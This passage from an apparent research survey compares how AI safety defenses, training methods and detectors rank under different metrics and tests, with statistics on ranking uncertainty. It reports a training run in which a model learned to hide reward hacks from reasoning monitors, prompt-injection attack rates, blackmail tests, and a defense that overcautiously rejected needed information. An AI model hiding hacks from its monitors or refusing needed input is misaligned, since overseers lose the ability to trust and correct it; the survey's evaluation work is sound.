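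CaMeL is the most secure defense in Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, but with it the agent completed only 15 of 57 ordinary tasks. With ROPE it completed 34, and without any defense 38. A simple way to compare them is to subtract a penalty for successful attacks:

value per task = clean utility − q × L × ASR

Here q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and L is the number of completed tasks that one successful attack would cancel out. The higher of ROPE's two ASRs is 6.4%, against zero for CaMeL, but ROPE's clean utility is 33.3 points higher. The two defenses tie when q × L is about 5.2. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, CaMeL is the better choice only if a successful attack does more harm than about 5,200 completed tasks do good. That could be true of an agent with access to a company's bank account, but it would be hard to argue for one that looks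 up restaurants.

Usefulness can also separate defenses that are nearly tied on security. In the static test by He and colleagues, PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON were within 0.6 points of each other on average ASR for Qwen. But utility under attack was 33.8% with PIGuard, 58.5% with MetaSecAlign and 37.7% with MELON, compared with 44.5% for the undefended agent. Only MetaSecAlign made the agent better at doing its job during an attack, and the other two made it worse.

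Under adaptive attack on the same model, the most secure defense isn't the best overall. RETA had the lowest ASR, 2.9% against 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, but also the lowest utility under attack, 55.8% against 69.2%. What a user wants is a run in which the agent does the job and ignores the attacker. He and colleagues don't report that share, but the two published figures limit it. If U is utility under attack and A is the ASR, then at most A of the runs can have done both tasks, so:

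U − A ≤ share of runs that are useful and secure ≤ U

The share is between 52.9% and 55.8% for RETA and between 56.7% and 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign therefore ranks higher on this combined measure wherever the true figures lie within those ranges, though its lead could be as small as 0.9 points. On Llama the two ranges overlap, so the published figures don't show which defense ranks higher. He and colleagues attribute some of RETA's lost tasks to overcaution, because the model sometimes rejected outside information it needed for the user's request.

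A ranking of defenses by usefulness can reverse on a different set of tasks. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 59.6% with ROPE, a difference of two tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, coding and everyday tasks. The agent completed 6.7% of those tasks with Progent, 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% with no defense. Four of the six researchers who built AutoDojo also designed ROPE, but Progent's drop is too large to depend on small choices in ROPE's favour. With ProtectAI, the agent completed only 1.7% of AgentDyn tasks, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 19.1% of the time.

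### When training changes the measure

Defenses are added around a model or change how it handles outside text. Developers also use training to change a model's general behaviour, and they judge the result by comparing the model before and after training. This comparison ranks two systems, and their order can also reverse under a different test.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe such a case at Google. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good grade without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.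 The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer would have ranked the later model as safer by monitoring its reasoning for talk of shortcuts, but as less safe by inspecting its solutions. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The word count therefore fell much further than the number of hacks that a developer could have caught by reading the reasoning.

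Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model in the main run to stop mentioning it. The main run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. The direction of the change is still a good reason for caution, and Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Once a developer trains against a signal, a fall in that signal is much weaker evidence that the behaviour has become rarer.

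### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also improve a score without changing the measure, by training on material that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), from Anthropic, compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour, while other training did improve the audit results.

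One of the alternatives was to train the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although this taught the model to reason about someone else's choice, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. The test alone would have shown an improvement from both direct training and the alternatives, but the audits showed that only some of that improvement extended beyond the test. A developer who needed only a better test score would therefore have had no reason to prefer the alternatives. The ranking didn't fully reverse, though, because direct training could hardly have beaten a score of about zero on the test.

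The results were similar when He and colleagues trained Qwen in three ways to resist prompt injection. The first used only fixed attacks, the second used attacks that another model generated during training, and the third was the complete RETA method. The table compares them with the untrained model. The static attacks in the test come from different families than those used in training, and the adaptive column shows results for one of the six adaptive attacks.

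| Training | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Complete RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Training on fixed attacks lowered both attack rates by about seven points and clean utility by almost 18 points. The three methods keep the same order in every column, so a static test would have been enough to identify the best one here, probably because the test used unfamiliar attacks. If it had reused the training attacks, training on fixed attacks could easily have looked much better than it was.

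Without further training, RETA also had a lower attack success rate than MetaSecAlign on two other benchmarks: 9.1% against 16.2% on Agent Security Bench, and 0.1% against 4.2% on InjecAgent. The order held for new tasks and tools, but both benchmarks use fixed attacks, so they don't test an attacker who adapts to either defense.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some training aims to make a model forget, for example so that it can't help anyone build a weapon. An obvious test is a multiple-choice exam on the dangerous subject, but a low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has only stopped showing it. To tell the two apart, a tester can retrain the model briefly and see how much comes back. The tester also needs to know how much harmless knowledge the method destroyed. Suppose two methods start from a model that scores 70% on the dangerous exam and 65% on a general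 one, both with four options per question:

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exam, after removal | 26% | 32% | A |
| Dangerous exam, after brief retraining | 64% | 40% | B |
| General exam, after removal | 62% | 55% | A |

Method A is better for a model available only through the developer's service, because users can't retrain the model and method A preserves more of its general knowledge. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, method B better serves the purpose of the removal, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. A ranking based on the first row alone would put method A first in both cases.

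Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25% on average, so a score below that on an exam of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily better. A model that scored 5% would be choosing wrong answers far more often than chance, so it must still be able to recognize many of the right ones. A ranking that rewards the lowest score would put this model ahead of one that had lost the knowledge and was guessing.

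## Do detectors keep their order when the error metric changes?

PIGuard, which fell sharply under adaptive attacks, is a detector. Companies also use detectors to look for jailbreaks, false answers, lies and hijacked agents. There are several ways to combine a detector's misses and false alarms into one number, and the choice can change which detector ranks first even if the test items, labels and detectors' scores stay the same.

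In the table, TP are harmful items that a detector flags, FN are harmful items it misses, FP are harmless items it flags, and TN are harmless items it lets through.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of harmful items flagged (another name for the TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | The share of harmless items let through (1 − FPR) | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Precision | The share of alarms that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) |
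| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 |
| AUROC | The chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one | Area under the ROC curve |

The ROC curve plots a detector's TPR against its FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. If one detector's curve is above another's everywhere, that detector has the larger area and a higher TPR at every FPR. But if the curves cross, the detector with the larger area may be worse at the thresholds people will use.

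### A million transcripts

Suppose a company wants to search a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are harmful. It can set either of two detectors, X and Y, to a false positive rate of 0.1% or 5%. Either detector would wrongly flag about 999 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts at the lower rate and about 49,950 at the higher rate.

| FPR | Detector | Harmful found | Total alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
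|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | X | 300 | 1,299 | 23.1% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | Y | 600 | 1,599 | 37.5% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 5% | X | 950 | 50,900 | 1.9% | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 5% | Y | 800 | 50,750 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.88 |

A team that can read 1,600 transcripts should choose Y, and a team that can read 51,000 should choose X. If the curves are straight lines between these two thresholds, X overtakes Y at an FPR of about 3.4%, or roughly 34,400 alarms. Switching from Y at a 0.1% FPR to X at a 5% FPR finds 350 more harmful transcripts but adds about 140 false alarms for each extra one.

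X ranks first by AUROC. Joining the known points with straight lines gives an area of 0.96 for X and 0.89 for Y. Y is ahead at the lowest FPRs, but X is ahead at FPRs above 5%, which make up 95% of the plot's width.

In the table, X has a higher best balanced accuracy than Y, but Y has a higher best F1. The F1 ranking also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, the same detectors would have best F1 scores of 0.95 for X and 0.86 for Y, putting X ahead.

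Precision depends on the base rate π as follows:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

At fixed thresholds, two detectors keep their order by precision when the base rate changes, because the one with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR always has the higher precision. But the base rate does affect which threshold is worth using. If a tenth of the million transcripts were harmful, going from Y at 0.1% to X at 5% would add only about 1.3 false alarms for each extra harmful transcript caught, and many more teams would choose X.

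Test sets rarely have realistic base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

### A policy that flags everything

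R-Judge, the benchmark in which models label stored records of agents' actions, uses F1 as its official metric. Of its 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so π is 52.7%. A policy that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which gives:

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

The constant policy has a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 doesn't include true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for recognizing a harmless record. Balanced accuracy does include them, and the constant policy scores only 0.5 on it.

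The next table shows how the ranks of some of the 18 models from the earlier comparison change with the metric. The recall and F1 values are calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy, which are rounded, so models with adjacent F1 ranks may be in the wrong order.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 (1) | 0.85 (1) |
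| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 (2) | 0.76 (6, tied) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 (7) | 0.79 (2) |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 (14) | 0.76 (6, tied) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 (15) | 0.52 (17) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 (16) | 0.51 (18) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.49 (18) | 0.59 (15) |
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Across all 18 models, Spearman's rho between the F1 and balanced accuracy rankings is about 0.79, and DeepSeek-V3 comes first on both. Some other models compare differently depending on the metric. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags almost everything, practically ties with o3-mini on F1 but is 24 points behind it on balanced accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano also change places. A buyer looking for the best reviewer would choose the same model on either metric, but a buyer limited to small models might not.

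Balanced accuracy has a different weakness. It penalizes missing a tenth of the harmful items as much as flagging a tenth of the harmless ones. In the million transcripts, 100 missed harmful transcripts would count the same as 99,900 false alarms. Balanced accuracy summarizes reasonably well whether a model can tell the two classes apart, but it is a poor guide to the work the model would create where harm is rare.

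### Jailbreak detectors at a low false positive rate

Published results include crossings like the one between X and Y. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open-weight models and twelve families of attack. Three are published methods, MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, which look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model as it processes a prompt. The fourth is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The fifth, windowed perplexity, looks only for stretches of improbable text, such as the strings of odd characters that some attacks add.

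The table gives averages over the twelve families, with ranks in brackets. The "caught" columns show the share of attacks detected with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | Llama-2 AUROC | Llama-2 caught | Llama-3 AUROC | Llama-3 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 (1) | 36.3% (1) | 0.938 (3) | 41.6% (1) |
| GradSafe | 0.937 (2) | 22.0% (2) | 0.947 (2) | 20.0% (2) |
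| MTK | 0.935 (3) | 12.5% (4) | 0.962 (1) | 17.4% (3) |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 (4) | 7.9% (5) | 0.591 (5) | 1.2% (5) |
| Perplexity | 0.574 (5) | 17.1% (3) | 0.595 (4) | 16.0% (4) |

On Llama-3, MTK has the highest AUROC, but the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK at the 1% setting. At the 5% setting, MTK is first again, with 74.2% against 68.3%. The detector with the highest AUROC ranks first on only one of the four models at the 1% setting, and on three at the 5% setting.

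Perplexity is an example of how ROC curves can cross. On Llama-2 its average AUROC is close to guessing, but it catches every attack in a family called SAA, which adds a suffix to the request, while the other four detectors catch none at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that reliably catches a few kinds of attack and is useless for the rest has a poor AUROC, but it can still be useful when false alarms have to be rare.

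Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their results are not a ranking of the published detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for three. The comparison between MTK and the linear probe doesn't depend on those adaptations. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't produce exactly that rate on new prompts, which also complicates the comparisons. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect had the larger area, but MTK caught more attacks at the 1% setting (36.9% against 26.8%). MTK also flagged 2.0% of the harmless test prompts, against 0.6% for HiddenDetect, so it may have caught more attacks only because its threshold was more lenient. On Llama-3, the linear probe beat MTK even though it raised slightly fewer false alarms.

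The harmless prompts used to set the threshold also matter. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 and the linear probe caught 95.4%. Those thresholds flagged 23.6% and 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts. When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, MTK caught 57.0% of attacks and the probe caught 70.5%. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detectors, separates weak scores from a badly placed threshold by giving balanced accuracy both at one common threshold and at thresholds set on each dataset.

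A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a measured false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Two testers who both aimed for a 5% false positive rate could easily get very different detection rates.

### When attacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and decide whether someone has hijacked the agent. They calculated how each detector would do if 2% of sessions were hijacked. The table covers three detectors they trained, along with AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Average precision is precision averaged over thresholds, weighted by the recall each threshold adds. The last three columns use a threshold set to catch 80%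 of attacks in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Precision | Recall | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.382 | 23.8% | 68.2% | 58 |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.232 | 7.6% | 77.1% | 203 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 3.3) | 0.856 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 76.9% | 185 |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 5.4% | 79.5% | 294 |

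At this base rate, even an AUROC of 0.879 comes with about twelve false alarms for each correct one. The order of the detectors is still fairly stable. The detector that reads the sequence of tool calls is clearly best on every measure except recall, where it comes last because its threshold turned out to be stricter than intended on new sessions. Ranking by recall alone would put the behaviour detector first, with five times as many alarms.

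AlignmentCheck does better than the behaviour detector on AUROC and at the chosen threshold, but worse on average precision. The behaviour detector is better among the few sessions with the highest scores, which count heavily in average precision when attacks are rare. At a threshold that catches more than three quarters of attacks, AlignmentCheck raises fewer false alarms. A team that reads only the most suspicious sessions might therefore prefer the behaviour detector, even though it has the lowest AUROC of the four detectors.

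Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. For the detector that uses tools and behaviour, precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions only and 3.9% against harmless sessions designed to be difficult. Two papers that assume the same attack rate could still report precisions that differ by a factor of three.

### Different labels for the same answers

A detector's score also depends on how the test items are labelled as harmful or false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this for hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer to a factual question is wrong. Many earlier papers had labelled an answer a hallucination if it scored low on ROUGE, which measures how many words the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The study compared these labels with those from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers by meaning.

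The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question sets. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers several times, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were, based on the probabilities it assigned to them. LN-Entropy is another measure of uncertainty, while eRank, EigenScore and LogDet are computed from the model's internal state.

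| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) |
| EigenScore | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) |
| Perplexity | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) |
| LN-Entropy | 0.547 (5) | 0.617 (5) |
| LogDet | 0.545 (6) | 0.520 (6) |

Five of the 15 detector pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. The top three are nearly tied under ROUGE, but the reversal is larger on the NQ-Open question set. There, eRank scores 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.778 with ROUGE labels, compared with 0.632 and 0.742 with the judge's labels.

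Answer length may partly explain the changes in AUROC. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, and eRank and EigenScore both correlate strongly with length. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore agree with labels that mostly depend on it. But perplexity correlates with length just as strongly on Llama, and its AUROC hardly changed, so length can't be the full explanation.

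The judge's labels are probably closer to the truth than ROUGE's. On 200 answers that people also checked, the judge had an F1 of 0.83 and ROUGE had 0.57. The researchers chose these answers to include many on which the two disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. The ranking was more stable when the prompt included five example answers, which encouraged short replies in a standard format. Among the five detectors tested both ways, changing the labels reversed the order of five of the ten pairs without examples and two of the ten with them.

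A simple baseline can be hard to beat under the better labels too. With the examples, the variation in length between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.751 on Llama, slightly above EigenScore. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found something similar for small models that run on a user's own device. A simple word-overlap detector came first on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen2.5-3B it came third of four, and semantic entropy moved from last to first. But each AUROC rests on only five to twelve correct model answers, too few to establish a reversal.

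### Guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of guard models (safety filters such as Llama Guard) on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Among the nine models with results for both sets, Qwen3Guard-8B fell from first, with 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts, to fifth, with 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B rose from sixth to first, although its accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 51.0%. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (Spearman's rho = 0.10).

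Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have learned the public prompts in training. The metric may also explain part of the change. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, so accuracy on them is almost the same as recall. A policy that flagged everything would score 93.1% and beat all nine models. The two best models on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, were the least accurate on harmless prompts overall, at 64% and 66%, compared with 88% or more for the other seven. They may rank highest mainly because they flag more readily. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate would show how much of the reversal remains.

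Young also recommends judging guard models by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a detector that guessed at random would have no drop, so a small drop is only useful in a detector that was accurate to begin with.

F1 can exaggerate such a failure. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. An F1 of zero means that the detector caught no harmful prompts at its threshold. It doesn't show whether harmful prompts still got higher scores than harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would help. *GuardNet* therefore ranks detectors by their best F1 at any threshold. If half the prompts are harmful, that best F1 is always at least 0.667, because a threshold low enough to flag everything gives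 that score.

Abbasi and colleagues have stronger evidence of a reversal among detectors of hijacked agents, because AUROC doesn't depend on a detector's flagging threshold. A detector that reads the full text of an agent's record had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, compared with 0.856 for AlignmentCheck. On AgentDojo, the text detector scored 0.520 and AlignmentCheck scored 0.930. The text detector had learned traces of how AgentDrift's records were generated, such as the token "2026", which rarely appeared in attacked records. AlignmentCheck was trained on neither benchmark, but Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so its score there may be somewhat inflated.

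A good AUROC on new data is not enough to choose a detector. AlignmentCheck had almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo whether it ran on Llama 3.3 (0.930) or Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). But with AlignmentCheck's published rule for raising alarms, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% for the Llama version and 32.0% for the Claude version. On AgentDrift, the Llama version had the higher precision, 7.3% against 5.4%.

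How well a deception detector works also depends on the kind of material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe raised AUROC over the baseline by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. But in tests on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline.

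### When nobody knows the threshold yet

A researcher who develops a detector often doesn't know who will use it, how common harm will be or how many alarms anyone can read, and AUROC can be calculated without guessing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main metric because it tests whether a model's internal state distinguishes lies from true statements at all, though it acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms. AUROC also uses every item in the test, whereas a threshold for 1% false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on about ten of them.

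Sometimes the choice of metric hardly matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors that notice when an agent trained by trial and error meets unfamiliar conditions. For eight of nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR at a threshold that caught 95% of cases. That threshold is lenient, so the result doesn't show that the order would hold if false alarms had to be very rare.

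The reply to the argument for AUROC is that even when the exact threshold is unknown, some thresholds can be ruled out. Nobody will review half of all harmless transcripts, yet FPRs above 50% make up half the width of the ROC plot. Privacy researchers had this debate earlier about membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anybody.

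Carlini and colleagues then compared real attacks on an image classifier. Of seven earlier methods, the one with the lowest balanced accuracy (53.5%) had the highest TPR (2.2%) at an FPR of 0.1%. Two methods with a balanced accuracy of 59.4% had a TPR of 0.0% at the same FPR. Spearman's rho between the seven methods' rankings on the two measures is about −0.67. The choice of metric changed the order of the older methods, but the researchers' own new method came first on both measures.

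A developer who doesn't know the threshold can publish the whole ROC curve, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale to make the low rates readable, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. A buyer can then look up the rate that fits their own review budget. Measuring the low end of the curve takes many harmless examples, because an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm in 1,000 examples and about a hundred in 100,000.

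## How can a real reversal be told from chance?

Many of the reversals so far come from tests with a few hundred prompts, and on a test that small two models can change places by luck. Suppose one model responds harmfully to 8% of all prompts of some kind and another to 10%, and a tester gives each model its own random set of 400. The standard error of the measured difference (roughly, how far it typically lands from the true one) is:

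SE = √(0.08 × 0.92/400 + 0.10 × 0.90/400) ≈ 0.020

The standard error of the measured difference is about 2 percentage points, the same size as the true difference. The less safe model therefore looks safer in about 16% of such tests. Two testers who run the test independently would get opposite orders about 27% of the time, even with identical judges, software and definitions of harm. Reducing the chance of a wrong order to 2.5% takes about 1,600 prompts per model.

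### Giving both models the same prompts

A cheaper remedy is to test both models on the same prompts, so that an unusually hard set counts against both. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the first model responds harmfully, and c the share on which only the second does. With n shared prompts, the standard error is:

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Only prompts on which the two models behave differently help tell them apart, so the error in the comparison depends on how often they disagree. Both columns below describe the same two models, with rates of 8% and 10% on 400 shared prompts.

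| | Unrelated failures | Mostly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond harmfully | 0.8% | 6% |
| Only the first does | 7.2% | 2% |
| Only the second does | 9.2% | 4% |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Chance of the wrong order | 16% | 5% |

Pairing usually helps because models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. It doesn't help if their failures are unrelated, and it slightly increases the error if each model tends to fail where the other doesn't.

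A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula. The tester resamples the 400 prompts, as Zhang did, keeps both models' results for each prompt, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval. With mostly shared failures and a measured difference of 2 points, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 4.4. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of a pair resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero, so the order of this pair would be unresolved.

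To show that a ranking reversed, the differences on the two tests must have opposite signs, and each must be larger than its margin of error. Suppose model A leads by 5 points on one test and model B leads by 1 point on another, and each lead has a margin of error of 2 points. The gap between the models has changed by more than chance would explain, but B's lead on the second test could still be due to chance.

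Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, checked their own reversals this way. They studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The usual calibration scores favor accurate models. If two models give every answer 100% confidence, the one that makes fewer mistakes scores better, even though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the usual scores and again after controlling for accuracy. The order reversed in 265 comparisons. For the median reversal, the two measures still ranked the models in opposite orders in 91.9% of paired resamples, so at least half of the reversals would fail a 95% standard. Those that fail may still be real, but the data are too weak to establish them.

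### Ranks near the top of a list

The same resampling can produce an interval for a model's rank if the tester ranks all the models again in each resample. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. Two models tied for first place with a score of 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. The 80% interval for each leader ran from rank 1 to rank 6.

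An ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied. If one of two equally good models leads by luck, every resample is drawn from data that already contain that lead, so the leader comes out ahead in too many of them. Xu and colleagues address this by drawing only 268 of the 500 tasks each time. These smaller resamples are noisier, so a lucky lead affects the result less.

They also estimate that the leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high. The model at the top of a long list of close competitors probably owes part of its score to luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. On a safety leaderboard, the lowest attack success rate is probably a little too low for the same reason.

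### What resampling the prompts leaves out

A bootstrap over prompts measures only how much the result would vary with other prompts of the same kind. Zhang acknowledges that the intervals in the judge-wording experiment leave out randomness in the judge and in the models' responses, because each model answered each request once. Wang and colleagues likewise ran each model once per benchmark. To include that variation, a tester has to collect several responses per prompt, have the judge score each response more than once, and resample at each stage.

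Whether models can be told apart also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analyzed 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, the general knowledge exam, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they used the same scores but treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, the uncertainty intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Only the wider intervals apply to subjects beyond those tested.

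Safety tests often have fewer independent units than their prompt counts suggest. The blackmail and leaking test that Wang and colleagues used has 100 decisions per model, which gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But the decisions come from two kinds of scenario, and the models' scores on the two correlate at just 0.54. A bootstrap over the 100 decisions would miss most of the uncertainty about how a model behaves in a third kind of scenario.

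A high average correlation can also hide changes in which models rank safest. When Wang and colleagues resampled AgentHarm's 44 tasks, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original, but a model in the safest quarter stayed there only 79% of the time.

### Seven models or eighteen

The choice of models is another source of chance, and adding prompts does not reduce it. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance on AgentHarm and on R-Judge (Spearman's rho = +0.02). Among the first seven they tested, however, models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (rho = −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognizing harmless records.

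The team then drew random sets of seven from the 18. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would reach 0.5 about as often, and 0.64 roughly one time in seven. Another correlation in the study, between R-Judge specificity and MMLU scores, fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

Several of the rank correlations in earlier sections are based on only four to seven systems. They describe how those systems changed rank, but they are poor estimates of how well two measures agree in general. Even the study of 18 models is small. The team calculated that a study of that size would detect a true correlation of about 0.62 four times out of five, and weaker ones less often, so a rho of +0.02 doesn't rule out a moderate relation.

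### Rankings that survived a change of judge

Some rankings hardly move when testers deliberately change the procedure. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 879 prompts, in Bengali and English, about harms specific to Bangladesh. Claude Opus 4.7 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 15,822 responses. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated closely (rho = 0.981), although the judges disagreed about many individual responses (Cohen's kappa = 0.787).

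*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models that direct robots respond to physical hazards. GPT-5 was the main judge, and two other judges rescored five of the models. Claude Sonnet 5's scores ranked the five in the same order as GPT-5's on both parts of the benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores gave the same order on one part, but on the other they reordered three models that GPT-5 had placed within 1.9 points of each other. With 1,092 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two such models is about 2 points if their failures are unrelated, so GPT-5's scores had not clearly established the order of those three. Cui and colleagues also recalculated the average scores, giving each type of correct response equal weight. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of 15 models was 0.96, which corresponds to about two swapped pairs out of 105.

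In both studies, many gaps between models were much larger than the effect of changing the judge. In the Bengali test, the share of partly or fully harmful responses ranged from 3.9% to 89.5% across models, while the two judges' overall rates differed by 3.6 points. In EmbodiSafety, no score moved by more than 1.5 points when the judge changed. Wide gaps are also consistent with Zhang's finding that the safest and least safe models kept their places under all twelve wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU ranking held across 100 wordings of the prompt even though the middle models were close together, probably because averaging over 5,700 questions per wording made even small differences stable.

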